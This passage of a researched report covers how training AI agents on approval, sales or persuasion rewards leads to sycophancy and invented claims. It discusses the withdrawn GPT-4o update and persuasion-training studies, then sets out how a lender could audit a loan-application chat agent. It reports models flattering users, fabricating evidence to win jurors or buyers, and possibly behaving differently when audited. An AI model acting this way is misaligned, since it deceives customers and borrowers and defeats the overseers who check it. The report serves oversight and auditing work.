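| 12 | 57 per cent | 51 per cent |

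Nobody has loosened a cutoff or told the agent to mislead anyone. The completion rate barely moves for six months and then rises, which managers will probably welcome. In real training, developers also use other data and rewards that can limit such behaviour. One study of the general problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), examines what happens when developers train a model too hard against another model that predicts human ratings.

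### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small changes to a lender's settings can add up in the same way.

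| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials look good.

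The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in the trial. Only the expert testers raised doubts independently of those ratings, and OpenAI had no rule for giving their doubts any weight.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It gives no figures for how sycophantic the model became and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the explanation is plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how training on human preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs.

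Time spent chatting has a similar weakness as a target. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation was over 50 per cent longer than after other messages. Messages of romantic interest, from either side, predicted conversations more than twice as long. People who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the correlation does not prove that the messages kept them talking. But a firm that rewarded long conversations would still reward those with these messages.

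### Models trained to win buyers, voters and jurors

Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the winning version. Another, called text feedback, also had it predict what the simulated people thought of each. A separate model then checked the results for false or harmful content.

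These are the results for text feedback. The first column of figures shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Audience preferred the trained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
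| Elections, Llama | 54.9 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |

False content rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The sales result is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests, because the summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. And if each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, the 14 per cent rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much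 too large to be chance.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They used cases from historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with a small Qwen model playing the prosecutor and a larger one the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of guilt.

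Before training, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised a juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10 per cent, and the larger raised it by 37. After 100 training steps against that juror, both raised it by 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, a task they had not been trained on. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

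Wei and colleagues then tested several remedies. Written guidance on which tactics to avoid helped at first, but its effect faded as training continued. Training a model to recognise invented claims made it nearly perfect at recognising them and left its use of prohibited tactics almost unchanged. The most effective remedy was to change the reward itself:

reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of prohibited tactics used

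With the penalty, a prohibited tactic had to move the juror by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. This cut the use of such tactics by 55 to 72 per cent, depending on the model and its earlier training. Persuasiveness rose by about 26 to 49 per cent, compared with roughly 75 to 130 per cent without the penalty.

The formula penalizes each type of tactic once per trial, so a second invented claim in the same trial adds no penalty. That may be one reason distortion fell less than coercion. The same judge model set the penalties and later counted the tactics, so some of the improvement could come from wording that the judge fails to detect.

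### Evidence that sales training can be safe

These studies used small models and simulated audiences, but Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a trial with real customers. Over five months, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to options including no agent and Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent. Returns and complaints were slightly lower than with no agent, and auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages. Tannenbaum also cites an earlier experiment on a large retail platform, in which a chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent without increasing returns or lowering ratings.

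Javo's training rewarded progress towards a sale, but it also included 34,000 examples that taught the model to respect limits, for instance by not inventing discounts. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales test, at 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01. On a test of following store policy, it scored 58 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the full version and 65 per cent for the model before any sales training. The trial suggests that developers can train for sales safely if they also train for honesty.

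Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. Javo's revenue per visitor was 10 per cent higher than with no agent and 17 per cent higher than with GPT-5.2 in the same chat window. This implies that adding GPT-5.2 cut revenue by about 6 per cent, which needs explaining. Shopping also gives quicker feedback than lending, because a customer can return an unsuitable sofa within weeks, while an unsuitable mortgage may take years to fail.

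### Lending today

Upstart, an online lending marketplace, uses machine-learning models to judge applicants. In the third quarter of 2025 its latest version, Model 22, approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates in response to signs of economic stress. Upstart (2025) told investors that its conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent. It made 428,056 loans, about 69,000 fewer than it would have made at the earlier rate.

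American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that Upstart's share price fell 14.8 per cent even though its profits beat forecasts. The chief executive said the model was "overreacting", but in the results published the same day (Upstart, 2025), he had said the platform was "performing exactly as designed".

Shareholders of the lending platform Upstart allege in one suit that a model calibrated too conservatively had reduced approvals and revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) adds that Upstart acknowledged it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative on credit. The complaint, Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), alleges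 that the company periodically calibrates its models to improve accuracy and automate more approvals.

People therefore still adjust these systems by hand, as they did before 2008. Upstart's model may have been too strict, and nothing here shows that the company loosened its standards to please investors. But Upstart lost an eighth or more of its market value within a day of reporting too few loans, while losses from making too many would take much longer to appear. Outsiders can see the conversion rate, which also depends on whether customers accept the offer, but they can't see whether there is an approval target or who sets it.

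Recent official findings on AI lending mostly concern unfair refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined car lenders whose models sometimes used more than 1,000 inputs. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the lenders kept any input that their analysis found improved accuracy, without checking by how much. They also had not tested whether the reasons they gave applicants for refusals were accurate.

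In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts that it had not tested its models for unequal effects and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Metrey, *No AI Law?*, 2025). The settlement requires an inventory of models, yearly tests and a new test whenever a model changes. Those requirements would also help an overseer find objective drift, but none of the allegations concerns a model tuned to approve more loans.

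Lenders are also starting to use language models. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) introduced a test of selling skill that covers financial services, with help from wealth-management staff at the Chinese company Bairong. Half the score depends on how likely the simulated customer is to buy, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the product suited the customer.

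Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that examiners now want banks to map their use of AI in lending and explain who oversees it and how they could shut it down. Federal law requires a licence for human loan officers but not for AI ones, though Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, points out that regulators still look for a responsible person.

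### Auditing a loan-application agent

The lender's chat agent from the training example can be used to test the checks. Suppose the agent talks to 10,000 people a month, the lender uses a conventional scorecard to decide which completed applications to approve, and the developer retrains the agent monthly.

The lender states that the agent helps people apply accurately, but the agent's training rewards only completed applications. An overseer should ask for the exact reward, just as they would ask for a loan officer's pay plan. If a completed application earns one point, a misleading line that raises the chance of completion from 40 to 60 per cent gains the agent an average of 0.2 points. If an automated checker catches half of these lines, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 0.4 points to outweigh that gain. The lender should also keep one measure out of the reward, such as the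 share of stated incomes that employers confirm, so that it doesn't test the agent only on what the agent has already learned to maximise.

The log of settings needs more entries than a mortgage system's did. It should include the agent's written instructions, the reward, the choice of training conversations, the checker and the underlying model, which a vendor may replace. Every retraining needs its own entry, even if no setting changed. To see what a retraining did, the lender can run 500 saved conversations through the old and new versions. The lender should run each conversation several times because the agent words its replies differently each time. With five runs of each, a rise in the rate of misleading replies from 1 to 3 per cent would produce about 75 misleading replies instead of 25.

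Inputs are in some ways easier to check than they were before 2008. If an AI agent keeps asking about overtime until a borrower's debt-to-income ratio falls from 57 to 44 per cent, the transcript records every step. A reviewer can list the figures that changed after the agent's messages and ask for evidence. To test whether the agent generally inflates incomes, the lender can randomly give some applicants an ordinary web form instead. If file checks find overstated income in 18 per cent of 600 applications from the agent and 12 per cent of 600 from the form, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent may also persuade different kinds of people to complete the application, so the reviewer should compare the two groups' jobs and credit scores before attributing the difference to the agent's wording.

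Default predictions can fail even if the scorecard hasn't changed, because analysts fitted it to applications that people completed without the agent. Frequent retraining makes this hard to trace. By the time the first loans are two years old, the lender will have replaced the agent 24 times. The lender could keep the original version for a random tenth of applicants, if that version is safe to run. At 1,000 loans a month, two years would produce 2,400 loans from the original and 21,600 from later versions. Once all of them have aged, the lender could detect a rise in the default rate from 2 per cent with the original to 3 per cent with later versions, but could not identify which retraining caused it.

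People therefore need to read conversations as well as loan files. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations a month would expect to find two misleading ones at the start, about seven after three retrainings and 20 after six, while the completion rate would have risen by only two points. An automated judge can read all 10,000, but people must also sample the conversations it does not flag. If the judge flags 500 and reviewers find misleading lines in ten of 200 that it did not flag, it is probably missing about as many as it catches. The judge should be a different model from the checker used in training. Reviewers also need the power, which OpenAI's expert testers lacked, to delay a release when something seems wrong but no test yet measures it.

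Unlike a scorecard, an AI agent may behave differently when an outside auditor tests it. Wei and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising their own invented claims during a persuasive conversation than when asked directly. An auditor therefore can't reliably predict what an agent will tell customers by asking it whether a statement is true. The auditor should send in test applicants who look like ordinary ones and compare the results with real transcripts. If misleading lines appear in two of 500 test conversations and 15 of 500 real ones, either the tests are too easy to recognise or they miss something that real customers do.

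The auditor can also vary the agent's incentives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives a customer-service agent a private note that cash refunds count against its record, without mentioning deception, and uses a neutral note as the control. For the lender's agent, one note could set a target for completed applications. The auditor should also test the agent as it was before tuning, because training may not be the only cause of deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents bidding against each other often deceived even before any self-improvement. *TourMart* (2026) offers a method the auditor could adapt for checking whether commissions influence recommendations, which it applies to AI travel agents. Real transcripts may be the auditor's best evidence, and the lawyer Peter Idziak told Sexton's publication that he expects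 examiners to start asking for them.

The lender should first release a new version to a small random share of applicants, with limits that can stop the release even if the completion rate is high. In Tannenbaum's trial, an agent was paused on two sites after weekly monitoring found unauthorised discount offers. If reviewers expect two misleading lines in 200 conversations, the lender could stop a release when they find more than six. It should also be able to restore the previous version within a day, as OpenAI did. Restoring it protects later applicants but doesn't undo loans already made on false incomes, so the lender should hold applications from a new version until someone has verified the figures.
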